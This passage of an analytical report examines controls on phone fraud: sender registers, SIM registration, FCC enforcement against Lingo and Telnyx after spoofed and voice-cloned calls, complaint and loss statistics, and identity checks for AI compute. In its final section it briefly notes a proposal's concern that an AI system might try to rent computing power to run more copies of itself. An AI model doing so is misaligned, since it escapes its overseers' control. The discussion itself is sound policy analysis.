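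Finland chose a voluntary register of sender names for text messages. ENISA's *Overview of spoofing in Finland* (2024), a presentation to the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes how phone companies block texts that use a protected name unless the registered owner sent them. They also block texts from abroad that show Finnish numbers. Slides published by the central bank, Bank of Finland's *Toimijoiden rooli maksupetosten torjunnassa*, report that several million texts a year are filtered through the name register. They also report €88 million in proceeds from online fraud in 2025, which shows that stopping millions of texts does not necessarily reduce total losses.

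Australia made its register compulsory on July 1, 2026, and texts from unregistered senders now carry the label "Unverified." It is too soon to judge the result. Australia could improve on Singapore's evidence by publishing separate counts of scam reports for registered names, ordinary numbers and messaging apps.

### Registering every SIM card

Compulsory SIM registration is the hardest of these rules to evaluate. It is also the most similar to a bank's customer check, because all subscribers have to identify themselves.

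The Philippines began registering SIM cards in December 2022 and cut off unregistered cards after July 2023. Financial institutions sent the central bank about 16,246 reports of crimes and losses in 2022, 40,572 in 2023 and 40,780 in 2024, according to BusinessWorld. Gross losses were ₱5.67 billion in 2023 and ₱5.82 billion in 2024.

Reports rose by 150% in the year when people were registering, then leveled off. SIM registration probably did not cause the rise, and these figures measure its effect only roughly. They include hacking and card fraud as well as phone scams, and banks may have reported more because they were looking harder. The total did not fall sharply, but other crimes could have hidden a smaller fall in phone scams.

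Scammers in the Philippines may also have switched from texts to calls. A honeypot study of robocalls by Altwlkany and colleagues cites a report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN that scam texts fell in 2025 while scam calls rose by 78% in the third quarter. We would expect this if texting had become harder for scammers, but the two changes do not show how many switched. If calls rose by 78% from 100,000, the extra 78,000 would offset only a small part of a fall of several million texts. However, each call may do more damage than a text, because a live caller can respond to a victim's doubts.

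The fall in texts also came two years after the SIM registration deadline, which makes it harder to credit registration with the fall. If registration had been the main obstacle, it should have discouraged callers too, because a SIM card can be used for both calls and texts.

From 2009, Mexico required mobile users to link their lines to their identities in a register, mainly to reduce extortion and kidnapping by phone. Many users registered by text message, with little checking that the details were their own. Senators who supported repeal cited a 40% rise in extortion between 2009 and 2010, and Mexico had abolished the register by 2012. The weakly checked register did not stop extortion from rising, but the rise does not prove that it made matters worse, because extortion was already growing amid wider violence. Mexico began another compulsory registration of mobile lines in January 2026.

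There does not seem to be a good cross-country study of fraud before and after SIM registration. The GSMA, the mobile companies' trade association, said in 2016 that it knew of no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, so they have a reason to be skeptical, but governments that favor it have not produced a convincing counterexample.

Fraud can remain common in countries that require SIM registration. Altwlkany and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 83% of adults in Kenya, 77% in South Africa and 73% in Nigeria had encountered a scam. All three countries require registration. So does China, whose police ministry reported intercepting 2.75 billion fraudulent calls in 2023. These single-year figures are evidence that registration doesn't eliminate fraud, but they can't establish whether it reduces fraud, because any of these countries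 might have had even more without it.

### What each rule needs to know

The rules with the best results require the least information about the caller. To block a call from abroad that shows a false domestic landline number, a phone company needs to know only the number and that the call came from abroad. For a mobile number, it also needs to know whether the phone itself is abroad. Neither check uses identity documents, so a stolen passport does not help a fraudster get past them.

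The operator of a business register has to establish which organization owns each name. That takes a real identity check, but only for a few thousand organizations, most of which already appear in public records. A fraudster who wants to send texts as the bank DBS would have to claim a name that the register already lists as belonging to DBS.

SIM registration depends on shops and websites that earn money from each sale to correctly identify an entire population. The Philippines registered more than 100 million cards. If one in a thousand carried a false or borrowed identity, fraudsters would have more than 100,000 to use. In 2023 Philippine investigators told the Senate that they had registered a SIM card with a photograph of a monkey. Registration creates a record that may help the police after a call, but it does not stop the call by itself, and it does not reach a fraudster abroad who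 never buys a local card.

These differences probably explain part of the gap in results, but the evidence is also uneven. Finland and Singapore counted exactly what their border rules prohibit, while the Philippine figures cover almost every kind of crime against bank customers. A careful study of scams from domestic SIM cards might find that registration helps more than the Philippine totals suggest. For now, registration has the weakest record because nobody has demonstrated a fall in fraud, though nobody has shown that it fails.

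Border blocking also stops only one method, calling from abroad with a false number. It stops nearly everyone who uses that method, but in the displacement formula's terms, the share who switch to another may be high. It suited Finland, where most calls from abroad carried false numbers. It would probably achieve less in the United States, where most traced calls now seem to start within the country. A fraudster like Ellis, who rents a real number from a domestic company, would pass every border check described here.

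## Cases in which customer checks failed

Border checks cannot stop Ellis, so the company that serves him must do so through its customer check. Regulators have published detailed records of several callers whom such checks missed. These records can show where a check failed, but not how often checks succeed, because a fraudster whom a provider turns away makes no calls to investigate. The recorded crimes are also unusual. One caller imitated the president and another called the FCC's own staff, which gave investigators more reason to pursue them than a single call to Joan would.

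### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, potential voters received 9,581 calls with a recorded message that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official, according to CyberScoop. She had no part in the calls and was running a write-in campaign for Biden.

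The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024) traces the calls through a chain of people and companies:

1. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, ordered the calls.
2. Voice Broadcasting Corp., which sells recorded-message campaigns, took his order.
3. Life Corp., under the same ownership, supplied the equipment that sent the calls.
4. Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, put at least 3,978 of them on the phone network and signed every one at level A.

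An acquaintance of Kramer's made the recording for $150 with publicly available software, according to a commissioner's statement that the FCC published with the notice. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, concluded that the software came from ElevenLabs. Within a week of the calls, Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. ElevenLabs could do this because it ran the software itself and could link the audio to an account, but voters had already heard the message. Its later block on public figures' voices might have forced Kramer's acquaintance to find another tool, but it would not protect Sam, who is not a public figure.

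#### What Lingo knew

Lingo knew its direct customer, Life, well. Life had used its network for 16 years, and Lingo had researched the company and seen nothing alarming in its traffic. But Lingo knew nothing about Kramer, who was two companies further back in the call chain, or about whether Life had the right to show Sullivan's number as the caller ID.

Lingo relied on a one-page form dated July 2, 2021, two days after the deadline for large phone companies to adopt STIR/SHAKEN. Life ticked a box on the form certifying that it would identify its own customers and had verified their link to the numbers they used. Lingo then gave all of Life's calls an A-level attestation, including those that showed numbers from other phone companies.

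Lingo argued that this contractual promise was enough. The industry standard partly supports this argument, since it lists a business agreement among the ways a signer can establish a customer's right to a number. The FCC replied that a provider cannot use a blanket form to shift all verification to the customer. The FCC has the better case, because Life signed the form two and a half years before the calls and could not have vouched for a number that Kramer had not yet chosen. Lingo had also told the FCC a month earlier that its equipment had signed the calls at level A "inadvertently," which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate policy.

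The FCC wrote that proper customer checks would probably have exposed the hoax. Checking Life's identity probably would not have, because Life was a real company that used its real name. Checking the number would have been more useful. Lingo could have seen that it had never assigned Sullivan's number to Life, and then asked for evidence or signed the calls at level B. A lower level alone would not have stopped the calls, because phone companies deliver most level B calls. To protect the voters, Lingo would have had to refuse calls from numbers it could not verify.

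#### The trace and the settlement

The trace was fast compared with earlier investigations. By January 31, ten days after the calls, the Industry Traceback Group had identified Lingo as the originating provider. On February 6 the FCC told Lingo to stop carrying illegal calls, and told all other US phone companies that they could block Lingo's traffic if it did not act within 48 hours. But the primary had taken place on January 23, two days after the calls, so even a three-day trace would have come too late for voters.

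In May 2024 the FCC proposed to fine Lingo $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls the agency had verified. The law allowed up to $24,496 per violation. Shortly before the FCC released its notice, Lingo disclosed that it had signed 13,235 calls from Life that showed Sullivan's number. That was more than Life had reported to investigators. The FCC left the new figure out because it had no time to check it.

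Lingo settled in August for $1 million, payable in four installments over a year, or about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls. The FCC's *Order* (2024) also sets out the checks that Lingo agreed to run:

- Lingo may give level A only to calls from numbers that it supplied to the caller itself.
- A business that buys a SIP trunk, an internet connection that carries many calls at once from a customer's own phone system, must supply much the same business records that the FCC proposed in 2026 for high-volume customers. It must also confirm that no court or agency has found that it broke robocall rules.
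- An upstream phone company must supply the same information and have an active filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Lingo must also get confirmation from the traceback group that the company has answered every request on time for the past 12 months.
- Lingo may not accept cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash as payment for calls.

Only the plan's limit on level A would clearly have changed how Lingo handled Kramer's calls, although the FCC called the plan "historic," according to RCR Wireless' *Settlement includes “historic” compliance plan, FCC says* (2024). Life could probably have produced most of the documents, and nothing on the list requires Lingo to identify its customer's customers. The traceback requirement is the best of the upstream checks because it relies on an outside record of the company's conduct, not its own assurances. The settlement's compliance terms expire in August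 2027, but the FCC can extend them by a year for each violation.

#### Kramer's fine and trial

Although Kramer placed none of the calls himself, the FCC held that he had initiated them because he wrote the script, hired the acquaintance, chose Sullivan's number and directed a company to send the calls to Lingo, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024. Kramer admitted his role and said he had wanted to prompt stricter regulation.

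New Hampshire prosecuted Steve Kramer, who commissioned the robocalls imitating President Biden's voice, for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of every charge. His defense argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had not approved its date. The verdict did not cancel the FCC's fine, which is based on the federal law against harmful caller ID spoofing. The League of Women Voters and some New Hampshire residents also sued for damages, and named Lingo, the telephone company that carried the calls, as a defendant.

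On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court settled the dispute over whether the FCC can fine people without a jury, holding that the agency's penalty process does not violate the Seventh Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). The vote was 8–1. But Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) reports that the Court reasoned that FCC penalty orders only state the agency's views, and that companies need not pay right away. By the same reasoning, the FCC's order against Kramer is valid, but the government can make him pay only if the Justice Department sues him and wins.

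### Telnyx and the false FCC team

On February 6, 2024, the day the FCC warned Lingo, someone opened two accounts with Telnyx, a Texas company that sells internet calling and other communications services. The customers called themselves Christian Mitchell and Henry Walker and gave the same address in Toronto, according to Gizmodo. Over the next day, the accounts sent 1,797 calls. A recorded voice greeted people by their first names and offered to connect them to the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team," which does not exist. One person who pressed 1 was told to pay $1,000 in Google gift cards to stay out of jail. The people called included more than a dozen FCC employees and some of their relatives.

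Telnyx noticed one of the accounts during a routine review of new users, closed it on February 7 and reported it to the FCC the same day. Telnyx blocked both accounts within 17 hours of the first call.

On February 4, 2025, the FCC proposed fining a voice provider $4,492,500. This was its first case for breach of the customer rule itself, according to *FCC Proposes First of its Kind $4.5 Million Penalty on Voice Provider* (2025) by the law firm Wiley, which had represented Lingo.

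#### The alleged failings

Telnyx had collected a name, an email address, a physical address and an IP address for each account, but no telephone number. The FCC said the company did not independently verify these details and overlooked obvious contradictions between them. The Toronto address belonged to a Sheraton hotel, and the IP addresses were in Britain. The customers paid in Bitcoin, but the FCC said it did not base the alleged violation on this.

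According to Devine, Bagg and Smith in *Client Advisory*, Telnyx had checked the applicants with an outside vendor, whose report showed no previous wrongdoing. Such a report can identify a known offender, but it would find no history for an invented name.

The FCC had no standard fine for breaking the customer rule. It borrowed the $2,500 per call that applies when a company accepts calls from a domestic provider with no database filing, and has since proposed to make this the standard amount. The result was a much larger proposed fine than Lingo's for a similar number of calls:

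| | Lingo | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Direct customer | A company it had served for 16 years | Two accounts opened that day |
| How the provider came to light | Traceback | Its own report, confirmed by traceback |
| Calls used to calculate the fine | 2,000 | 1,797 |
| Proposed fine per call | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Proposed total | $2,000,000 | $4,492,500 |
| Outcome | $1,000,000 settlement | No final decision announced |

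The FCC said it would have considered a higher fine if Telnyx had not reported the account so promptly. This gives providers only a weak incentive to report, and one in the same position might decide it is better off closing the account quietly and hoping that nobody traces the calls.

#### Telnyx's defense

Telnyx's lawyers, Martin, Daniels and colleagues (2025), replied that the company had done what the rule required. The FCC had said when it adopted the rule that it did not expect perfection. They argued that if one customer getting through is enough to prove a violation, a provider is liable under the rule however careful it was. They added that only 1,117 of the calls connected.

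They also objected to the standard the FCC applied. Its notice took its examples of adequate checks, such as corporate records and proof of a physical address, from the settlement with Lingo. The FCC published that settlement six months after the calls on Telnyx's network and described the checks as additions to the ordinary rule. Devine and colleagues likewise wrote that Telnyx had broken no clear rule.

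This objection is persuasive about the list of documents, because a company can't follow a list that does not yet exist. But the FCC's other criticism does not depend on the list. Telnyx already had a Canadian hotel address and a British internet address for the same new customer, and it needed no guidance to ask why. The mismatch was a good reason to ask before allowing hundreds of calls, though it did not prove fraud, since a traveling salesman might have produced it.

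Limiting calls from new accounts might have worked better than requiring more documents, which the callers could have forged. If Telnyx had capped each new account at 50 calls in its first 24 hours, the two accounts could have made at most 100 calls, 94% fewer than they did. Better identity checks might have helped more with tracing the callers afterward, because the FCC never managed to identify the person behind either account.

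Telnyx also said that it blocks about half of all attempted sign-ups, and that only about 0.2% of its customers are ever the subject of a traceback request. Enforcement cases leave out figures like these, but the figures do not show how well the checks work. If 1,000 people tried to sign up, 100 of them were fraudsters and Telnyx blocked 500, then at least 400 of those blocked would not be fraudsters. The block rate would be the same whether Telnyx had caught all 100 fraudsters or none. The low rate of traceback requests is also weak evidence, because investigators trace so few calls.

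#### The present state of the case

The accusation hurt Telnyx before the FCC reached any decision. The Industry Traceback Group suspended the company. Communications Daily's *Telnyx* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the group had readmitted it, which Telnyx said the FCC had recommended. In the company's later Supreme Court filing, *Brief of Telnyx LLC as Amicus Curiae*, Martin, Crown and colleagues (2026) wrote that the readmission came about a year after the suspension and that Telnyx had lost many customers and substantial revenue.

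In late 2025 the FCC drafted a notice that cited Telnyx as an example of action against "bad actors." Telnyx asked the FCC to remove the reference because nobody had ruled on the accusation, according to the National Law Review's *Telnyx Tells FCC to Back Off* (2025). The FCC kept the reference in the final version. The case was still pending in February 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have announced a decision since. The Supreme Court's ruling in June rejected Telnyx's argument that the FCC could not fine it without a jury, but Telnyx can still argue that it complied with the rule.

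### Callers hidden behind a provider's customer

Kramer reached Lingo through companies that sell calling services to others. Twilio, one of the biggest sellers of telephony APIs, had the same problem on a larger scale. In January 2023 the FCC sent Twilio a cease-and-desist letter over robocalls for MV Realty, a Florida company that paid homeowners a small sum for the exclusive right, lasting up to 40 years, to sell their homes. MV Realty placed the calls through PhoneBurner, a dialing platform, which used Twilio to put them on the network.

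An identity check would not have exposed MV Realty, because it traded openly under its own name. But the attorneys general of Florida, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had already sued the company over its contracts, so a search for its name could have revealed the lawsuits. PhoneBurner, the dialing platform, was best placed to run that search because it dealt with MV Realty directly. Twilio could know PhoneBurner well without knowing who was calling. If the FCC is right that its rules already cover dialing platforms, PhoneBurner has a duty to check such customers itself.

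A provider can also fail to check the phone companies that send it calls. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2026) proposes a $4.5 million penalty against Voxbeam Telecommunications for apparently breaking a rule on foreign calls that show US numbers. A US company may accept such calls only from providers with a filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database. Unlike Lingo's check on Sullivan's number, this check requires only a search of a public register, without documents or any judgment about the customer.

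### A cloned voice on a messaging app

In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and used AI to imitate the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable of July 3, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, and left voice messages for at least two of them. The department thought the impostor wanted information or access to accounts. Officials said the attempts had failed, and the department warned its diplomats about them.

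No originating provider carried these Signal messages, so nobody had to sign them, answer a traceback request or check the sender under the FCC's customer rule. Signal requires a phone number to open an account, and the company that supplied the number might have known who was using it. But the number only has to receive a code once. After that, messages travel over the internet, and the phone company cannot see whom the user contacts.

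Signal could not have recognized the voice either, because it encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can hear them. It also keeps very few user records, which protects dissidents and reporters but leaves investigators with little evidence. Users choose their display names, so the official-looking address did not show who the sender was. Signal could refuse names that resemble government addresses, but an impostor could still use the name Marco Rubio, which may be other people's real name.

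A voice-cloning company might have stopped the Rubio impostor earlier. Rubio's speeches are easy to find online, so a service that accepted a ticked box as proof of consent would have cloned his voice, while one that blocked the voices of well-known politicians could have refused. If the impostor used an open-weight model, the ministers' best protection was to call Rubio's office on a number they already had.

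## Complaints, losses and surveys

If the controls described so far protect people like Joan, national totals of complaints, losses and unwanted calls should eventually fall. In the United States, complaints about unwanted calls fell by 58% between 2021 and 2024, then rose by a quarter in 2025. Unwanted robocalls also rose in 2025 but returned to about their 2024 level by 2026. Reported losses to phone fraud grew.

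### Complaints to the Do Not Call Registry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) keeps the National Do Not Call Registry, a list of more than 258 million phone numbers that most telemarketers may not call. People can complain to the FTC about unwanted calls, and its *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) counts these complaints for years ending on September 30.

| Year | All complaints | About robocalls | Robocall share |
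|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | 68% |
| 2022 | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | 60% |
| 2023 | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | 55% |
| 2024 | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | 53% |
| 2025 | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | 61% |

Robocalls caused most of the increase in 2025. Complaints about them rose by 46%, while complaints about live callers rose by only 5%.

When it announced these figures, the FTC said that unwanted calls remained about 48% lower than in 2021, but the 48% is a fall in complaints about calls. The FTC does not verify complaints, and their number depends on how many people file them as well as on how many unwanted calls people get.

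Complaints can rise while calls fall. In July 2025 complaints jumped by a fifth from the month before, but the call-blocking firm YouMail estimated that scam and telemarketing robocalls fell by 3.7%, according to ConsumerAffairs. TransNexus' *FTC releases Do Not Call Registry Data Book for FY2025* notes that YouMail also reported a jump in scam robocalls that month, so people may have been reacting to a larger share of scam calls.

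### Two counts of robocalls

YouMail publishes one estimate for all robocalls, including school-closing notices and payment reminders, and another for scam and telemarketing robocalls only. The two estimates have followed different trends since 2024.

| Period | All robocalls per month | Scam and telemarketing robocalls per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 average | 4.40 billion | 2.14 billion |
| 2025 average | 4.38 billion | 2.47 billion |
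| July 2025 | 4.33 billion | 2.6 billion |
| February 2026 | 3.8 billion | 2.16 billion |
| July 2026 | 4.35 billion | 2.13 billion |

*YouMail Reports Robocall Volume Spikes in December*, from Digital IT News, gives the annual totals for all robocalls, and YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 3.8 Billion Robocalls in February* (2026) gives the February figures. The 2025 average for unwanted calls is based on an annual total of 29.6 billion, up 15.6%, from the blog of a company called ScamVerify. That increase is consistent with the rise of "more than 15%" that Teresa Murray of the US PIRG Education Fund described in Kane's *Robocalls on the rise, despite efforts to block them* (2026).

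PIRG's widely quoted average of 2.56 billion unwanted calls a month covers only January to September 2025. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) compares it with 2.14 billion a month in 2024, a rise of 20%. If the total for all of 2025 was 29.6 billion, the last three months averaged about 2.2 billion, roughly 15% less than the first nine. Calls had not returned to the earlier level in the 2026 months shown here.

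The drop came soon after the FCC removed nearly 1,400 companies from its database in August 2025. The removals may have helped, but most were for paperwork failures, and a few large callers could have stopped for other reasons. Do Not Call complaints show no sign of an immediate effect, since they were higher in September 2025 than in any other month of that fiscal year. YouMail reported in July 2025 that offers of dubious loans were the most common robocall campaigns.

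#### Errors from mixing the counts

Total US robocalls reached a one-year high in July 2026, and ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) described robocalls as "making a comeback." Unwanted calls, however, were 18% lower than in July 2025. Reminders and notifications had grown enough to offset that fall, unless YouMail had changed how it sorts calls.

ScamVerify's table of unwanted calls contains the opposite error. Its 2019 figure, 58.5 billion, is YouMail's total for all robocalls that year, as figures in a National Consumer Law Center report (2022) confirm. Its 2025 figure, 29.6 billion, covers only unwanted calls. The table therefore suggests that unwanted calls halved, although PIRG found slightly more of them in 2025 than in 2019.

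Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that robocalls in December 2025 were 5.7% below December 2024, but also 15.6% above the same period a year earlier. The second figure is probably for unwanted calls over the whole year.

#### PIRG's explanation for the rise

Murray and colleagues link the rise in 2025 to weaker compliance by phone companies. In September 2025, 44% of the companies in the FCC's database said they had fully installed STIR/SHAKEN, down from 47% a year earlier. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the companies may only have become more candid after the FCC approved a $10,000 penalty for false filings. The cable company Breezeline, for example, changed its status from complete to none and explained that it did not control the necessary network equipment. Such a correction would not have caused more robocalls.

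#### Comparison with the honeypot

The rise in 2025 is compatible with the decline that Prasad and colleagues measured at their honeypot, because their data end in May 2024, but the sources disagree about earlier years. From November 2021 the honeypot received about half as many calls a day as before, and Do Not Call complaints also fell steeply. Yet YouMail's total for all robocalls rose from 50.5 billion in 2021 to 52.8 billion in 2024. Altwlkany and colleagues found from PIRG's figures that robocalls had been rising for three years by 2025, which counts against growth in wanted calls as the explanation.

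Callers may have stopped calling the honeypot's numbers because the calls never led to a sale. Phone companies may also have blocked more calls before the phone rang, which would benefit subscribers and reduce complaints even if callers dialed as often as ever. Researchers could test the first explanation by comparing calls to the honeypot's numbers with calls to similar numbers that real people use.

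### Fewer calls or costlier ones

Americans told the FTC they lost $1.1 billion in 2025 to scammers who contacted them by phone call. The median loss was $1,835, up from $1,400 in 2022 and above the $1,000 median for fraud by text. Altwlkany and colleagues, who cite these figures, attribute the whole $1.1 billion to robocalls, but that total also includes losses to live callers.

A higher median loss fits the view that criminals now make fewer, better-targeted calls, but it could also mean that people with small losses stopped reporting them. A few large losses affect the total even more than the median. Reported losses to the FTC from all types of fraud reached $15.9 billion in 2025, and an FTC official attributed part of the increase to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

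#### The move to texts and social media

Phone calls were the second most common way for fraudsters to contact people in 2024, after email, according to the FTC. In 2025 they were third, at 17% of reports. Texts came first, while social media accounted for the largest losses, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. Those losses were eight times higher than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026).

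Part of the shift from calls to texts comes from how the FTC collects reports. Its database gained 70 data sources in 2025 (*Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2026). By that summer, about 40 new sources were reporting toll scams, in which a criminal typically texts a demand for an unpaid road toll (*Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2025). If phone calls account for 200 of 1,000 reports and new sources add 200 reports of texts, the phone share falls from 20% to 17%, although nobody gets fewer fraudulent calls.

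Other organizations that collect complaints disagree about the phone's importance. Phone calls still came first in 2025 in reports to the Better Business Bureau, a network of nonprofits that handles complaints about businesses. BBB (2026) also found that the share of reports involving a loss fell from 44% to 40%. In the National Consumers League's *Top Scams of 2025* (2026), complaints about phone contact fell by 42%, but the league received only 1,376 complaints in total and warns that they do not represent the country. The increase in fraud by text and social media is probably real, but these sources cannot show how many phone fraudsters switched to those channels.

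#### The FBI's total

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, up 26% from 2024. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses. The report groups losses mainly by type of crime rather than by how the criminal made contact, so it gives no total for phone calls. Many investment frauds begin on social media or dating apps, so it would be wrong to blame phone companies for the increase.

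Reported losses also depend on how many victims come forward. If true losses stayed the same but the share that victims reported rose from 10% to 12.6%, the FBI's total would rise by 26%. To account for unreported losses, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) projected from FBI data that online scams cost Californians $26.1 billion a year, more than the FBI recorded for the entire country. Such projections can suggest the scale of the problem, but they are a poor guide to yearly change because nobody knows whether the share of victims who report stays constant.

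### Cloned voices in official figures

The FBI added a label for AI to its complaint data in 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with. It applied the label to 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million.

| Type of crime | All losses | Losses labeled AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
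| Technical-support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

The label covers chat programs, fake profiles and videos as well as voices, and the FBI gives no separate total for voice cloning. The closest figure is for "distress" scams like the one against Joan, which the FBI describes as using a cloned voice to imitate a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, about one dollar in every 4,000 of the losses the FBI recorded. Some of these cases may not have involved a cloned voice.

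The FBI counts complaints that report AI-related information. This count mostly reflects what victims believed, and the FBI says many victims do not realize that AI may be involved. Others may suspect AI when the caller was only a good actor. Criminals were posing as grandchildren long before they could clone a voice, often by crying or claiming a bad connection.

Suppose 1,000 people fall for a distress call and 100 of them heard a cloned voice. If half of those 100 suspect AI, and so do 10% of the other 900, the FBI would receive 50 correct reports and 90 mistaken ones. The total of 140 would look close to the true figure of 100, but most of the reports would be wrong. When clones are rare, even a small error rate among people who heard an ordinary impostor can produce more mistaken reports than correct ones.

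Better evidence would have to come from recordings. Victims cannot usually replay a live call, but some criminals leave voicemail. Investigators could run a random sample of these messages through several detectors and ask voice-cloning companies to search their logs for the same words. Clones made with downloaded models would not appear in those logs, so only the detectors could catch them.

Headlines about AI fraud often claim more than the data support. The National Consumers League's *Top Ten Scams Report* announced that phishing and spoofing had nearly doubled "as AI-Powered Fraud Surges." The complaints the league received support the increase in phishing, but for the role of AI it cites "widespread evidence" that scammers use AI tools, not a count from those complaints.

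### Surveys about voice scams

Surveys can reach victims who never complain. The Pew Research Center, which recruits its respondents at random, found in 2025 that 31% of American adults get at least one scam phone call a day (cited by Murray and colleagues). People can report scam calls fairly well because they only have to recognize a scam. To report calls that used AI voices, they would also have to recognize that the voice was AI-generated.

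Companies with a commercial interest ran some of the best-known surveys on AI voices. In 2023 the security-software company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. One in ten said an AI voice scam had targeted them, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. In 2024 Starling Bank, which was promoting the use of family passwords against such scams, reported that 28% of British adults, which would be about 15 million people, had been targeted in the past year.

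Adding in acquaintances makes a rare event seem common. If a share *p* of people have been targeted and each respondent would hear about it from *k* others, the chance of knowing at least one target is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 30, the result is 26%. Many people can also report the same case, so nobody can convert the result into a number of crimes.

Careless answers also inflate survey counts. Suppose that five of 1,000 respondents really received a cloned call and 2% of the rest say yes by mistake. The survey would record about 25 cases, five times the true number. A larger sample would not help, because the number of mistakes would grow in proportion.

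These surveys are reasonable evidence that many people worry about cloned voices, but they are weak evidence of how many have heard one. A better survey would first ask whether a caller had pretended to be a relative, then whether the voice sounded like that person, whether money was lost and whether a recording exists. If researchers asked a random sample the same questions every year, as Ofcom does about suspicious calls, mistaken answers would matter less because a steady error rate has little effect on the trend.

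### The FCC's proposed scorecard

National totals cannot show which phone companies do a good job. In September 2026 the FCC's consumer bureau asked for comments on a public scorecard that would rate the companies (*Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Robocall Scorecard*, 2026). The scorecard is meant to help people choose a phone company that protects them and to push companies to improve. It is not a rule and would not judge whether a company had broken one.

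The FCC suggests two groups of measures:

- **Conduct.** Whether the company offers tools to label or block calls, labels or blocks them on its own network, answers traceback requests and signs calls. Enforcement actions could count against it.
- **Outcomes.** Complaints, the share of calls blocked, the share of legitimate calls blocked by mistake, how many illegal robocalls subscribers receive, and whether that number is changing.

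It makes sense to count mistaken blocks alongside blocked calls, since a company could otherwise improve its score by blocking every doubtful call. But none of the examples measures how well a company checks its customers. Most concern the calls a company's subscribers receive, whereas customer checks protect the people its customers call. Joan's mobile company could earn a top grade for blocking even if the company that served Ellis was never graded.

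The FCC's proposed ratings would leave out many of the companies that matter most for customer checks. They would cover companies that together serve the vast majority of retail customers, and exclude those that only carry calls for other phone companies. A small originating provider that welcomes illegal callers would probably have too few customers to be rated.

Size also affects the fairness of the scores. The FCC notes that 100 complaints mean more at a small company than at a large one. Dividing complaints by subscribers deals with that, but leaves the problem of luck. If a company can expect *E* complaints in a year, chance alone typically moves the count by about

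1/√*E*

as a proportion of *E*. For a company that expects 10,000 complaints, this is 1%. For one that expects four, it is 50%, so its grade could swing from good to bad without any change in its conduct. The FCC could combine several years of data for small companies, or publish a range instead of a grade.

Even a precise count of illegal calls cannot show whether a provider checks its customers well or just receives few applications from fraudsters. Suppose 100 fraudsters apply to one provider, which rejects 90, while ten apply to another, which rejects none. Each ends up with ten fraudulent customers, and if those customers behave alike, both providers will have the same count, even though only the first provider's checks stopped any fraudsters.

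The FCC could get a better measure by counting traced illegal calls per million calls that a provider originates, with a separate figure for accounts less than a month old. It would need to compare providers with similar customers, because one that serves call centers attracts more fraudulent applicants than one that serves households. Most small providers would have too few traced calls to be ranked this way. Test accounts, like those suggested earlier for telephony APIs, would measure a provider's checks directly, regardless of the customers it usually attracts.

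## Identity checks for computing power and AI models

Researchers, regulators and companies have proposed customer checks, similar to those on the phone network, for renting the computing power that trains large AI models and for using frontier models. Frontier models are general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced. The US government drafted a rule for computing power rentals in 2024 but does not appear to have finished it. AI companies check some users of frontier models, mostly by choice.

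### Checking who rents large amounts of computing power

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. Most developers rent this hardware from cloud companies because owning that much is impractical. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require these companies to check any customer who rents enough to train a frontier model.

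Part of Egan and Heim's case concerned a gap in export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on such rentals because it would take business from US companies and encourage China to build its own supply. They preferred to monitor rentals, since a cloud company can switch off a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip. The government could also use the checks to see who was building the most powerful models, including US developers.

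The check is modeled on those used in banking. A cloud company would identify the customer, its directors and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it, then compare the details with government registries. It would ask what the customer wanted the computing power for and whether the customer planned to sublet any. It would tell the government about high-risk customers, such as those with unclear funding or strong ties to a country of concern. The government could then order the company to pause or end the service.

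Egan and Heim also considered the case of an AI system that tries to rent computing power for itself, perhaps to run more copies. Requiring a real legal entity behind each account would make this harder.

#### One training run, measured in chip-hours

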